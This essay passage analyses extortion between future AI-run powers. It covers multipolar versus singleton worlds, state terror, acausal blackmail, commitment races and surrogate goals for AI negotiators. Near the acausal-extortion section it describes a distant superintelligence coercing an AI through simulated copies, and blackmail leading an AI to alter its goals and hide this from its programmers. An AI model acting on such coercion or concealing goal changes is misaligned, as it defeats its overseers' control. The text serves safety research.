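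Threats may become more numerous as the number of powers grows. Each of *n* powers can threaten *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible pairs of threatener and target.

| Number of powers | Threatener–target pairs | Each power's share of the world | Chance that at least one is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | 23% |
| 20 | 380 | 5% | 64% |

The third column assumes equal shares. The last assumes that each power has an independent 5 per cent chance of being reckless enough to carry out its threats whatever the cost.

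A world of 20 powers has 190 times as many pairs as a world of two. It would have 190 times as many threats only if every pair were as likely to quarrel as the League and the Union, but many pairs of powers have little to quarrel about. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman 1984) reports that the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used the number of pairs to study twentieth-century wars, treating each cluster of aligned states as one power. More pairs were followed by more war over the next five years, but the correlation was only 0.32, so the number of pairs accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Wayman objects that this measure gives every cluster the same weight. In 1960 a cluster consisting of Finland and Mongolia raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did.

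The suffering need not grow with the number of threats either. If no power would ever use more than 1 per cent of its computers to carry out threats, executed threats could take up at most 1 per cent of the world's computers, whether two powers owned them or 20. More pairs of powers might bring the total closer to that limit but could not push it higher.

Each target also has less to give. If two powers share 100 star systems equally, the League can demand 40 from the Union, but if 20 powers share them equally, each target has only five. A threat that takes 20 systems' worth of the League's resources to carry out would hardly be worth making against such a target, though the League could look for one that takes fewer.

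### One target split into ten

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann asks what would happen if Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. The answer probably depends on whether the ten would act together to punish her.

If they would not, Alice can deal with them one at a time. Suppose she has a separate button for each person, which costs her $50 to press, and she demands $100 from each. The ratios are the same as in her original threat to Bob, so each target has the same reason to pay. The other nine lose nothing when she ruins the tenth, and they may become more willing to pay. Baumann thinks splitting up would probably make things worse in this case.

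Suppose the ten share Bob's counterthreat, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs them $1,000 in total. If Alice threatens one person, she risks $2,050 to gain at most $1,000, which is all that person owns. Bob alone, with the same counterthreat, was still vulnerable to demands between $2,500 and $5,500. Splitting up removes that vulnerability because no single target has that much to hand over.

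The arrangement works only if the members keep their word. Once Alice has ruined one of them, revenge costs each of the other nine about $111, and each would rather leave it to the rest. Baumann describes protection against extortion as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. The more members a group has, the more tempted each is to let the others provide it.

Alice could also threaten all ten states at once. Simulated hostages suit this well, because the same torment would distress every state that cares about such minds. Suppose each state would pay up to $1,000 to prevent it, and Alice demands $300 from each and will relent only if all ten pay. If a state thinks each of the others is 80 per cent likely to pay, the chance that all nine will pay is only 13 per cent. Paying $300 then has an expected benefit of about $134, so the state refuses. If Alice would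 settle for nine payments, each state has a reason to hold back and hope the other nine pay.

Baumann suggests that such difficulties would make extortion less feasible. They make concessions less likely, but this protects the victims only if Alice expects them to refuse and therefore makes no threat. He isn't confident that splitting up would help, and says that joining together may be more promising. Ten weak states may be safer than one strong state if they trust one another, but are probably easier to exploit if they don't.

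### What the bystanders care about

When one of 20 powers threatens another, 18 others remain. If all of them would cut off trade with the threatener, it has far more to lose than it would in a world of two. If they don't mind what it does, they don't protect the target, and some may make threats of their own.

Baumann distinguishes two reasons why outsiders might object. They might dislike the harm itself, as they would if they also cared about simulated minds, or they might disapprove of extortion in general, whatever the extorter threatens to do. Only general disapproval would protect a target whose values nobody shares. But outsiders who disapprove of extortion may still accept retaliation, whereas those who dislike the harm will object in either case. A Union that is alone in caring about simulated minds therefore needs neighbours who oppose extortion on principle, and even they might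 not object if the League claimed to be retaliating for an earlier wrong.

Powers have some reason to adopt a rule against extortion. Extortion destroys value on average, so a power that cannot tell whether it will be a threatener or a target should want less of it. Baumann notes that a power confident it will only ever be the threatener lacks this reason. Twenty similar powers should therefore find it easier to agree on such a rule than one large power and 19 small ones, although the small ones need it more.

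### When a third power joins in

Fearon's argument that states can always find a bargain they prefer to war concerns two states. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that it can fail when three states bargain over a common policy, even if they know everything about one another and can bind themselves to a deal. Three powers can always divide star systems in a way they all prefer to fighting, but they may be unable to agree on a single rule for everybody, such as one on how much protection simulated minds should have.

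Suppose the rule can be anything from 0 (no protection) to 100 (full protection). Power A wants 0, B wants 20 and C wants 100. They are equally strong, whoever wins a war sets the rule, and each participant loses the equivalent of 10 points by fighting. A war between A and B would put the rule at 10 on average, so A will not accept a rule above 20. A war between B and C would put it at 60 on average, so C will not accept a rule below 50, and no rule satisfies both A and C.

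In Gallop's model, the third power can also keep the peace. If A attacked B, C would rather join in than let A and B settle the rule between them, and a war among all three would put the rule at 40 on average. A would expect this and so accept any rule up to 50. C would likewise expect A to join a war between B and C, and so accept any rule down to 30. All three would then prefer any rule between 30 and 50 to war. This protection would disappear if outsiders expected to lose too much by joining.

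Gallop reports that about 15 per cent of real military disputes with more than two parties became wars, compared with 2 per cent of those with two. Some of this gap probably arises because serious disputes draw in outsiders, so the figures don't show that adding a party makes war seven times as likely.

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that three is the most dangerous number of great powers, because any two can combine to crush the third. In a larger group, the third might find another ally. An older argument holds that three powers are safe, because if one attacks another, the third must help the victim or face a much stronger rival afterwards. The article offers little evidence for its view, only three cases from between the third century BC and the sixth century AD, but its reasoning applies to extortion as well as conquest. In a world of three powers, two that agreed to extort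 the third would have no other power to fear, so adding a fourth might make threats less likely.

### What the record of wars suggests

Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected war to become less frequent and less intense as the number of great powers rose from two to several. Wayman gives their two main reasons. With several powers, an enemy on one issue may be an ally on another, so hostility is less likely to harden. Each power must also divide its attention among more rivals, which makes a runaway arms race with any one of them less likely.

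Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view in the same year. He thought two superpowers could deter each other and restrain their own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. He also thought divided attention leads to miscalculation.

The point about attention may not apply to powers run by AI, which could assign a separate copy of an analyst to each rival. Waltz's worry about miscalculation seems more likely to apply. Threateners that misjudge a target's values end up carrying out threats they had hoped would make the target give in, and a power with 19 rivals has more chances to make this mistake than a power with one.

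Wayman tested these ideas on the major powers of 1815–1965, dividing the years by whether the two strongest held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. They held less than half for 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the interstate wars involving major powers began in those years. Wars were slightly rarer when power was more evenly spread, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But three-quarters of the wars that began in those years were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars in the remaining years were small. If executed threats followed the same pattern, spreading power more evenly would barely change their number but would make the worst ones more severe.

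Wayman also found that alliances matter separately from the distribution of strength. In the twentieth century, major powers tended to fight more in the years after they had gathered into two hostile camps, whereas in the nineteenth century they tended to fight less.

The number of great powers cannot explain some of the largest changes in how often they were at war. According to *The Past and Future of War*, great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71 per cent in the eighteenth, and 29 per cent between 1815 and 1914. Europe had several great powers throughout.

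Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, extends the comparison to a world with only one great power. Great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war from 1816 to 1945, when there were several, and 16 per cent from 1946 to 1989, when there were two. From 1990 to 2011, the United States was the only great power and spent 59 per cent of its years at war. Monteiro argues that this happened because weak states that opposed it no longer had another great power to protect them.

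The 59 per cent is 13 years out of 22 for a single country, so it is weak evidence of how lone great powers behave in general. William Wohlforth, whom Monteiro criticises, thinks a world with one great power is peaceful because no other state can hope to win a contest with it, and because it can settle other states' quarrels. Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but points out that other kinds of war remain possible.

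These figures don't count against a singleton. In Monteiro's definition, a world with one great power still consists of many independent states, and the strongest cannot control what all the others do. China, Russia and North Korea, for example, have nuclear weapons to deter the United States. Monteiro says that his theory would no longer apply if the leader could control the external behaviour of every other state. A singleton in Bostrom's sense has no independent rival within reach, whereas the United States after 1990 had many states to threaten and several that could threaten it. The American record is more relevant to the period Clifton sets aside, when one actor is far ahead but not yet fully dominant.

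### Fanatics who keep a small share

The growing chance that at least one power is reckless is more worrying if the others cannot remove that power, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* explains why they might not be able to. Althaus and his co-authors describe a lasting multipolar world in which fanatics might hold perhaps 1 per cent of the accessible universe. AI could help such a regime crush opposition at home, and extreme life extension or the emulation of human brains could let the same leader rule indefinitely.

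Strong defences might protect a fanatical power from far richer neighbours. North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, already deters much larger states by threatening enormous damage. The neighbours might also choose to leave the fanatics alone because they believe in non-interference, doubt that digital minds can suffer, or want help against a third power, as the Allies wanted Stalin's help against Hitler.

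Confining fanatics to 1 per cent of the universe limits the number of beings they can mistreat, but it limits their bargaining power much less. One per cent of the universe could hold an immense number of simulated hostages, and the powers that control the rest would have plenty to hand over. The fanatics' defences would also protect them from retaliation. Other powers could still refuse to trade with them, but this would do little harm to a regime that already trades with nobody.

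Althaus and his co-authors do not conclude that the other powers should eliminate such a regime at any cost, since the attempt could start a war. They think a world of several powers is plausible, and cite a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 74 per cent chance that transformative AI will lead to one. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also considers several competing AIs more likely than a single dominant one, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and the leading competitors are close together. These are reasons to expect several powers, but they do not show that one of them is likely to be fanatical.

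### Whether many AIs would be safer

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. They suppose, for illustration, that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. Humanity then has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if a single AI takes control, but if many share power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this view tentatively, and admit that lasting conflict among AIs could make people civilian casualties. If such conflict is likely enough, they say, gambling on one AI might be safer.

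Their argument concerns survival and the loss of power, and a minority of friendly AIs might well be enough to prevent both. The argument is less convincing about suffering, because friendly AIs give the others someone to threaten. A single AI indifferent to people might kill them all, but it would have no rival to influence by tormenting them. If one of ten AIs cared about people, the other nine could threaten to make people suffer to win concessions from it.

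If five of the ten cared, there would be 25 pairs with an indifferent threatener and a caring target. If nine cared, there would again be only nine such pairs, and the one indifferent AI would face nine others with a reason to punish it. Partial success in giving AIs human values could therefore create more openings for this kind of threat than either failure or near-complete success. Counting pairs ignores how the AIs would behave, and five caring AIs that defended one another might deter most threats. But an outcome that improves humanity's chances of survival could still increase the risk of deliberate suffering.

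Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model how many AIs would survive. In their simplest version, the leading AI permanently disempowers its rival if it can attack before the rival has caught up and built a defence. If the rival is 15 days behind and needs three more days to prepare, it is ready on day 18. An attack that takes ten days succeeds and leaves one AI in control, while one that takes 30 days comes too late.

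Several AIs are therefore most likely to survive where attack is slow and defence is quick. Those conditions would also make it hard to punish a threatener by force. In a world where many powers last, a threatener may thus have unusually little to fear from the others, unless they can punish it without getting past its defences.

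## Whether a single controller would have no one to threaten

Strong defences may protect a threatener from its neighbours, but not from a singleton, which by definition can overcome anyone in its domain. A singleton also seems to have no use for making threats, because extortion is a way of getting something from a party that can refuse. If the League ruled everything, it could take the disputed star systems without needing the Union to withdraw, and tormenting simulated minds would waste computing power.

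Bostrom gives some support to the idea that a singleton could stop others from extorting. He thinks any singleton could solve global coordination problems, which independent powers may fail to solve even when all of them would gain from a solution. His examples include arms races, which are costly even without a war, and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the colonists were racing for. Punishing extortion is a similar problem. If there were 20 powers, each would rather leave the job to the others, but a singleton could do it alone. It could also search every computer for hidden hostages. A singleton need not be oppressive. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise goes almost unnoticed.

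However, a singleton that can stop extortion may not want to. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, and Alice's threat to mistreat animals endangers neither. A singleton that didn't care about animals might not intervene between Alice and Bob.

A ruler who can take things may still need to threaten. Governments can seize property, but they collect most taxes by demanding payment and threatening penalties, because a threat that everyone obeys takes very little effort. Force alone also cannot take some things. A ruler can confiscate a farmer's grain, but needs the farmer's cooperation to get next year's harvest, and needs a conspirator's cooperation to learn the names of the other conspirators.

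### Terror against subjects

North Korea shows how a ruler can use threats to get this kind of cooperation. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) found that the police and security forces used violence to create "a climate of fear that pre-empts any challenge". For decades, the authorities commonly sent whole families, up to the third generation, to political prison camps for one member's crime. The commission estimated that hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died in the camps over 50 years, and that they still held 80,000 to 120,000 people.

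These threats even worked on people who had escaped. Most potential witnesses living abroad were afraid to speak to the commission, even in confidence, because it might endanger their relatives at home.

Punishing relatives makes most sense for a ruler who catches few offenders. Suppose a subject would gain 10 from a forbidden act, values their own life at 100 and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. The threat of execution creates an expected loss of only 5, which is too small to deter the subject. If the ruler also threatens to kill three relatives, each of whom the subject values at 50, the expected loss rises to 12.5, which exceeds the gain. If better surveillance raised the chance of being caught to 20 per cent, the threat of the subject's own execution would create an expected loss of 20, and the ruler would not need to threaten the relatives.

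Total surveillance might therefore make much of this terror unnecessary. If detection were certain, any penalty slightly worse than 10 would be enough. A ruler who could read minds would not need to torture suspects for information, and one with obedient machines would not need to frighten people into working. Bostrom mentions that mind control could keep a singleton stable, and a ruler who had it would have no refusals to punish. The only cruelty left would be cruelty the ruler wanted for its own sake.

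Surveillance that falls short of this could have the opposite effect. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators who cannot tell who opposes them have to buy off the general population. On this theory, digital surveillance identifies the radical opponents, so the dictator can repress them and spend less on benefits for everyone else.

North Korea's recent history fits both arguments to some extent. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), which covers 2014 to May 2025, found that surveillance technology had helped the government tighten its control, and that the authorities had reportedly become less rigorous about imprisoning relatives. But escapees described more executions from 2020, for offences that included distributing foreign media. People had once been able to bribe their way out of punishment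 for watching such media, but better surveillance and a more determined government made this harder.

The technology can't fully explain why the regime changed how it treats relatives, because the 2014 commission had already found that family imprisonment was less frequent than in earlier decades. North Korea also isn't a singleton. Many of its harshest punishments are for fleeing the country, contacting foreigners or watching foreign films, whereas under a world government there would be no foreigners and nowhere to flee.

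If a ruler of eight billion people imprisoned the same share of them as North Korea did in 2014, the camps would hold roughly 25 to 37 million. They might also last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution able to defend itself could pursue its agenda for millions of years, though this claim is about feasibility, not likelihood. At the lower figure, a million years of such camps would amount to 25 trillion years of imprisonment. The League's billion simulated minds, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience as much subjective time in 25 years. North Korean-style terror could therefore be vast and still smaller than one long-running threat between powers, unless the ruler also used simulated hostages, such as copies of a dissident's children.

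This is the best-documented exception to the claim that a singleton would make no threats. How likely it is depends mostly on who rules. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and democracies for less than 3 per cent. Those figures include deaths from wars and exterminations as well as killings meant to enforce obedience, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a democratic singleton would terrorise its subjects far less than a totalitarian one.

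### Factions under one government

A democratic singleton would have parties and regions with different goals, and they could threaten one another. Suppose the League and the Union have become provinces of a world republic. If the League's governor secretly built a data centre and threatened to torment simulated minds there, the republic could send inspectors, arrest the governor and shut the machines down. The harm would be limited by how soon the inspectors arrived and how many computers the province could hide. Such threats seem about as plausible as kidnapping within countries today, and much less dangerous than threats from an independent League.

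Legal threats would be harder to stop. The League's party might hold the deciding votes on a law to protect simulated minds and refuse to support it unless the Union gave up some star systems. By Baumann's test, this is extortion if the party would otherwise have voted for the law, though that would be hard to prove in court. Nobody would create suffering minds in order to bargain, but if the law failed, every company that profits from mistreating such minds could continue, and the harm could extend across the whole industry.

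Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies, to reduce the danger that one mistake ruins everything. But the more freedom these societies have to develop their own values, the more likely one will care about something another is indifferent to. A singleton that tried to protect itself from bad government in this way would have to police threats between its members more carefully.

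Distance could also weaken a single controller's hold. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a galactic government could not respond quickly to a threat made on the far side. It would have to appoint local enforcers and trust them, or their successors, to stay loyal. If a province became strong enough to defy the centre, the world would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The claim that a singleton faces no serious internal threats is therefore partly true by definition, and it tells us little about how long a real world government would remain a singleton.

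### The struggle to become the only power

The most dangerous period may come before a singleton forms. A power about to lose its independence permanently has more at stake than in an ordinary dispute, and the likely winner has less reason to protect its reputation as a trading partner, since it will soon need no partners.

A deal would also be hard to strike. Suppose the League is close to dominance and offers the Union 30 of 100 star systems forever if the Union stands aside. The Union expects that resisting would leave it with the equivalent of 20. Once the League is dominant, nobody can hold it to its promise, so the Union should accept only if it thinks the League is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. Otherwise the Union will resist, even though both sides would prefer a deal that the League could not break.

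The losing side might also threaten to create suffering in order to stop the winner. The threat would be risky, because the winner could punish everyone involved and nobody could intervene. A leader who expected to survive defeat would have good reason to back down, while one who expected to die anyway would not.

People who favour a singleton could make this period worse by trying to create one. Clifton asks how to encourage the concentration of AI capabilities without contributing to an arms race, and leaves the question open. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be harmful, and so could trying to prevent one. He also describes gentler routes, such as growing public support or the spread of shared values. But he notes that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government so far, the League of Nations and the United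 Nations, each grew out of a world war.

The suffering in such a struggle would at least be limited in time. Suppose the struggle lasts ten years and the rivals use 1 per cent of the world's computers to carry out threats. That equals using all the computers for a tenth of a year. If a permanently divided world had the same computers and used only 0.001 per cent of them to carry out threats, it would reach a hundred times that total in a million years. A bad transition could therefore be the lesser harm if it led to a lasting end to threats.

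But commitments made during the struggle might outlast it. A power might try to frighten its opponents by binding itself to punish them forever if it won. After winning, it would have to carry out the punishment even though it had nobody left to frighten. The harm could then last as long as the single controller did.

### Other civilisations

Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they are too far apart to affect one another. If two expanded until they met, they would become rival powers with different histories and possibly very different values, each with the resources of many galaxies to bargain with. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom argues that human civilisation is most likely not alone, and that the most powerful beings in the cosmos might include galactic-scale civilisations and superintelligences. Nobody has observed any such beings, so we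 can't say how likely two singletons are to meet, or when.

The suffering could exceed anything that powers descended from Earth could inflict on one another. But keeping power divided on Earth would not prevent it. An alien civilisation could threaten 20 human powers as easily as one, and could deal with them separately if they failed to act together. A singleton could at least adopt a single policy for everyone, but if it gave in, it could hand over everything at once.

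### Threats without contact

Some decision theorists think agents could influence each other even if no signal could ever pass between them. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* introduces the idea with a game for two copies of the same program. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $15 and the other gets nothing. An agent that considers only what its own choice will cause defects, because defecting pays more whatever the other copy does, so both copies end up with $1. An agent that recognises that its copy must make the same choice cooperates, so both get $10. Each copy acts on a prediction of the other's choice, without any message passing between them.

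The same reasoning might seem to allow threats. Suppose one agent can predict exactly what a distant agent would do, including that it would torment simulated minds unless it expected the first agent to concede. The first agent might concede even though nobody has contacted it. Writers call this *acausal* extortion because the threat works without a causal link between the two agents.

In 2010 Roko, a user of the LessWrong blog, suggested that a future singleton might punish people who had known about threats to human survival but had not given all their spare money to help prevent them. Its victims would be people from before it existed, so having no rivals would not make it harmless. Other users broadly rejected the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the blog, replied that a singleton that already existed would gain nothing by using resources on such punishment, and that no human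 knew enough about a future AI to give it a reason to do so.

Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, offers similar reassurance, comparing the computing power needed for such predictions to a planet-sized brain. One commenter agrees about humans but worries about what happens once advanced AI exists. A singleton that ruled many star systems might well have that much computing power, so this reassurance would not apply to it.

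Yudkowsky himself describes a danger to AI systems in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Imagine an AI that wants to do whatever its programmers want, and takes its programmers to be whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could exploit this in four steps:

1. It simulates a million copies of the AI, all with the same experiences as the original.
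2. The original AI predicts this and, like the keeper in Armstrong's thought experiment, concludes that it is almost certainly a copy.
3. In the simulations, the superintelligence causes the keystrokes, so the AI concludes that the superintelligence is probably its programmer.
4. The AI does what it thinks the superintelligence wants, and the superintelligence gains control of a region it may never be able to visit.

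This works only if the AI reasons this way about what causes its experiences and has goals that depend on the answer. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its part of the universe and to understand how their choices affect its predictions. The superintelligence would prefer the AI to believe in the copies without having to run any. A real superintelligence need not even exist, since the AI's beliefs about one cause the immediate damage.

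This form of coercion works by confusing the AI about where it is, and need not involve suffering. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists blackmail as a separate danger, in which the AI becomes convinced that a distant agent will do something very bad unless it changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. The page recommends designing early AI systems not to think about aliens at all. Arbital also warns that an AI imagining alien civilisations in enough detail might create conscious models of the aliens, and the same restriction would prevent this form of mind crime.

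The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone could stop a sophisticated AI from considering such things, but he is more optimistic about ordinary safeguards. In a comment on Yudkowsky's argument, he points out that an AI that kept wrongly predicting it was in a simulation ought to learn from its mistakes. One reply on the same page is that if the superintelligence really ran a million copies, the AI's belief would not be a mistake, so methods that remove only false beliefs would leave it in place.

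Yudkowsky argues that a singleton should ignore acausal blackmail. A distant agent gains nothing by creating victims if it can predict that the singleton will never respond. In 2010 he called this solution obvious but admitted he could not yet prove it formally. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is unconvinced by the decision theory that Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, and thinks its recommendations in cases such as blackmail are insane.

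The answer also fails against a distant agent that has already bound itself to carry out its threats. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that agents who choose their policies in advance still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, so choosing in advance does not end the race to commit. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

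Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes, expects any such dealings to involve a society of distant civilisations with shared norms, where some civilisations might refuse to deal with those that broke the norms. If he is right, a distant extortionist would have to consider how other civilisations might react. Raemon adds that the topic is far from settled.

The suffering could in principle be enormous, because a distant agent might control far more computers than any power originating on Earth. But acausal extortion depends on so many untested assumptions about how such agents reason that it should count for much less than terror or a violent transition, both of which have historical parallels. The threat of acausal extortion also gives little reason to prefer divided power. If there were twenty powers, each would need a sound policy for dealing with distant blackmailers, though each could give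 away only its own share of the world.

### What the absence of rivals achieves

An established singleton would have no peers within reach, which would remove the kind of threat that the League makes against the Union. It would still have subjects to coerce and could still meet outsiders. A divided world faces both of these dangers too, so they show only that a singleton would not eliminate threats, not that it would face more of them. The struggle for supremacy is different because it is a risk of moving from many powers to one. Anyone who recommends a singleton as protection against threats has to count the threats that rivals would make during that struggle.

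## Ways to defuse threats while power stays divided

A world that stayed divided would avoid the struggle for supremacy, but its powers could keep threatening one another indefinitely. If they could make such threats unprofitable, or ensure that carrying them out hurt nobody, dividing power would still limit cruelty, and its disadvantages would be much smaller than people who argue for a singleton assume.

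### Refusing every threat

The simplest policy is never to give in. As in a threat auction, this prevents the threat if the League learns of the policy before committing itself, but guarantees that the League will carry out the threat if it learns of the policy only afterward.

In the example with private information, the Union refused 40 per cent of the time without such a policy. If the League has a chance *x* of learning of the policy in time, it carries out its threat with probability 1 − *x*, which is below 40 per cent only if *x* is above 60 per cent.

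The Union's own threshold is lower. Without the policy, its expected loss was 32. With the policy, it loses 50 on average if the League has already committed and nothing otherwise, so the policy benefits it once *x* is above 36 per cent. Between 36 and 60 per cent, the Union would gain from adopting the policy even though this would lead the League to torment simulated minds more often.

The League might adopt its own policy of running the simulations whatever the Union has sworn, so that the Union never gains by swearing. A Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda on bargaining between AI systems gives a symmetrical example of a commitment race, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand if it discovered an incompatible one, but a rival that knew of the promise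 would demand more, so each has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional.

Baumann calls refusal policies "threatener-hostile" because they make threats less rewarding. A threatener may punish a target for adopting one, to discourage others, and the punishment would harm whatever the target really cares about. Baumann still thinks such policies might prove valuable.

### Punishing threateners together

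Other powers could also make threats unprofitable by agreeing to punish the threatener. If they punish the making of any threat, an expected penalty above 16 would deter the League, because its best threat earns it 16 on average. If they punish only the running of the simulations, the penalty adds to the cost of following through and would have to reach 80 to rule out every demand. A penalty of 40 would still cut the share of threats that the League carries out from 40 to 20 per cent.

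Punishing the threat itself takes fewer resources but is harder, because the League can make its demand in private and the Union may prefer to keep quiet if it means to concede. If the other powers learn of only one threat in four, the penalty has to exceed 64 to deter the League. The League could also threaten to torment minds if the other powers impose the penalty.

A common law against threats would settle in advance what counts as extortion, who judges it and what the penalty is. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought write that it is not obvious to them that a legal system which reliably prevented such threats would be agreeable to all and stable. They don't elaborate, but there are several difficulties. The League expects to profit from threats and would want compensation for signing, which would look a lot like extortion. The signatories would need a baseline that separates extortion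 from trade, and each would favour one that permitted its own tactics. A member that later grew much stronger could ignore the court. A court able to overrule every member would solve that problem, but it would come close to being a singleton.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about enforcement in general, because they expect superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible. Powers might then bind themselves to obey a court that had no army. But they warn that a majority may ban things that only a minority values. A court run by majority vote could also decide that tormenting simulated minds harms nobody, which would leave the Union without protection.

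### Deflecting threats to something harmless

Another approach is to accept that powers will threaten one another and try to make the threats harmless when carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first post on it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals". Yudkowsky considered a similar idea independently.

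In Baumann's example, Alice likes money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She therefore changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere, which would weigh about 880 kilograms. If Alice gives in, he gets his money as before. If she refuses and he follows through, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

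Humans can't easily change what they care about in this way, though Baumann suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books may be similar. But developers could give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start. For example, the Union might build a negotiator that objects to the League wasting its own computing time exactly as much as it objects to the League tormenting simulated minds.

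Suppose the League loses 19 by wasting the time, slightly less than the 20 it loses by running the simulations. The League will then prefer to threaten to waste the time. Its best demand rises from 40 systems to 40.5, and its average gain from 16 to 16.4. The negotiator still refuses about 40 per cent of the time, but no simulated minds suffer when it does, and the Union loses nothing that it originally cared about. The Union's expected loss therefore falls from 32 to about 24.

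One of Baumann's conditions for this to work is that the surrogate goal must not distract the agent when nobody is threatening it, so he chose an object that hardly ever occurs by accident. Alternatively, the goal could take effect only when somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade.

A surrogate goal must also be hard to attack at the same time as the original goal. If Alice wants to stay alive, "prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate, because Bob could violate both goals by killing her. Even if the two goals are separate, Bob might add a death threat to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice should object more strongly to larger spheres, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes threatens to make a bigger sphere instead.

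The most demanding condition is what Baumann calls threatener-neutrality, which requires the change to leave threats against the target about as attractive as before. If the change makes threats less attractive, threateners may punish the target for adopting it, and if it makes them more attractive, the target will face more extortion and lose more resources. A surrogate that is neutral at first may not stay neutral. Better mining technology, for instance, might make platinum spheres cheap, and threats against Alice would then become more common. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten in step with the original goal. Wasted computing time fits this advice fairly well in the Union's case, because the League would use the same machines for either threat.

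Baumann also mentions a more ambitious version, in which the agent dreads something its makers would welcome. The Union's negotiator might be built to dread the League running vast numbers of happy minds, so that if the League carried out its threat, it would do a great deal of good. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

### What the threatener believes and knows

A threatener chooses threats based on what he believes the target cares about. If Bob thinks Alice's concern about spheres is a ruse, he will threaten her life, and she will be no worse off than if she had never changed her goals. After the change, she has a reason to hide her new goal, since anyone who learns of it can use it against her. Baumann concludes that it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

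Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a conflict between two of his conditions. People infer what others value partly from their actions. Alice takes many precautions against dying but ideally spends nothing on preventing spheres, so an observer would conclude that she cares about survival and not about spheres. She could waste some money on sphere prevention to look sincere. AI systems might avoid this expense if developers could make the systems' goals open to inspection.

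The threatener also knows things that the target doesn't, such as how other powers would react to each kind of threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat and chooses the one with the smaller loss. The target can reduce the threatener's average loss from attacking the surrogate by µ, but the loss from each threat also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, in ways that only the threatener can observe. The table applies Baumann's formulas to a fully credible threat.

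| µ: average saving from threatening the surrogate | Chance that the threatener chooses the surrogate | Target's expected loss from weaker bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Raising the chance from 92 to 98 per cent increases the target's bargaining loss by almost half. Baumann finds that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any setting, but he thinks it could be if the threatened harm is very large, as when a power threatens billions of simulated minds.

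Simple uncertainty can have a similar effect. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) considers a threatener that knows how vulnerable the original goal is but has only a rough estimate for the surrogate. If the threatener is cautious, it prefers to target the original goal. Under one of Baumann's formulas, with moderate uncertainty (a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale), the threatener would choose the surrogate only if its median estimate put the surrogate's vulnerability about 65 per cent above the original's. Baumann doesn't know whether real cases involve trade-offs this severe.

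Surrogate goals are harder to use when a threat has several targets. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each family member adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to make one sphere then puts pressure on one person, while a threat to kill Alice puts pressure on the whole family, so Bob may go back to threatening her life. If everybody adopts the same surrogate, some people will lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted only others. Baumann proposes a shared rule that gives similar surrogates to agents with similar goals. It is unclear how agents would agree on such a rule, and some might gain by breaking it to choose a rare surrogate that few threateners target.

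### Safe Pareto improvements

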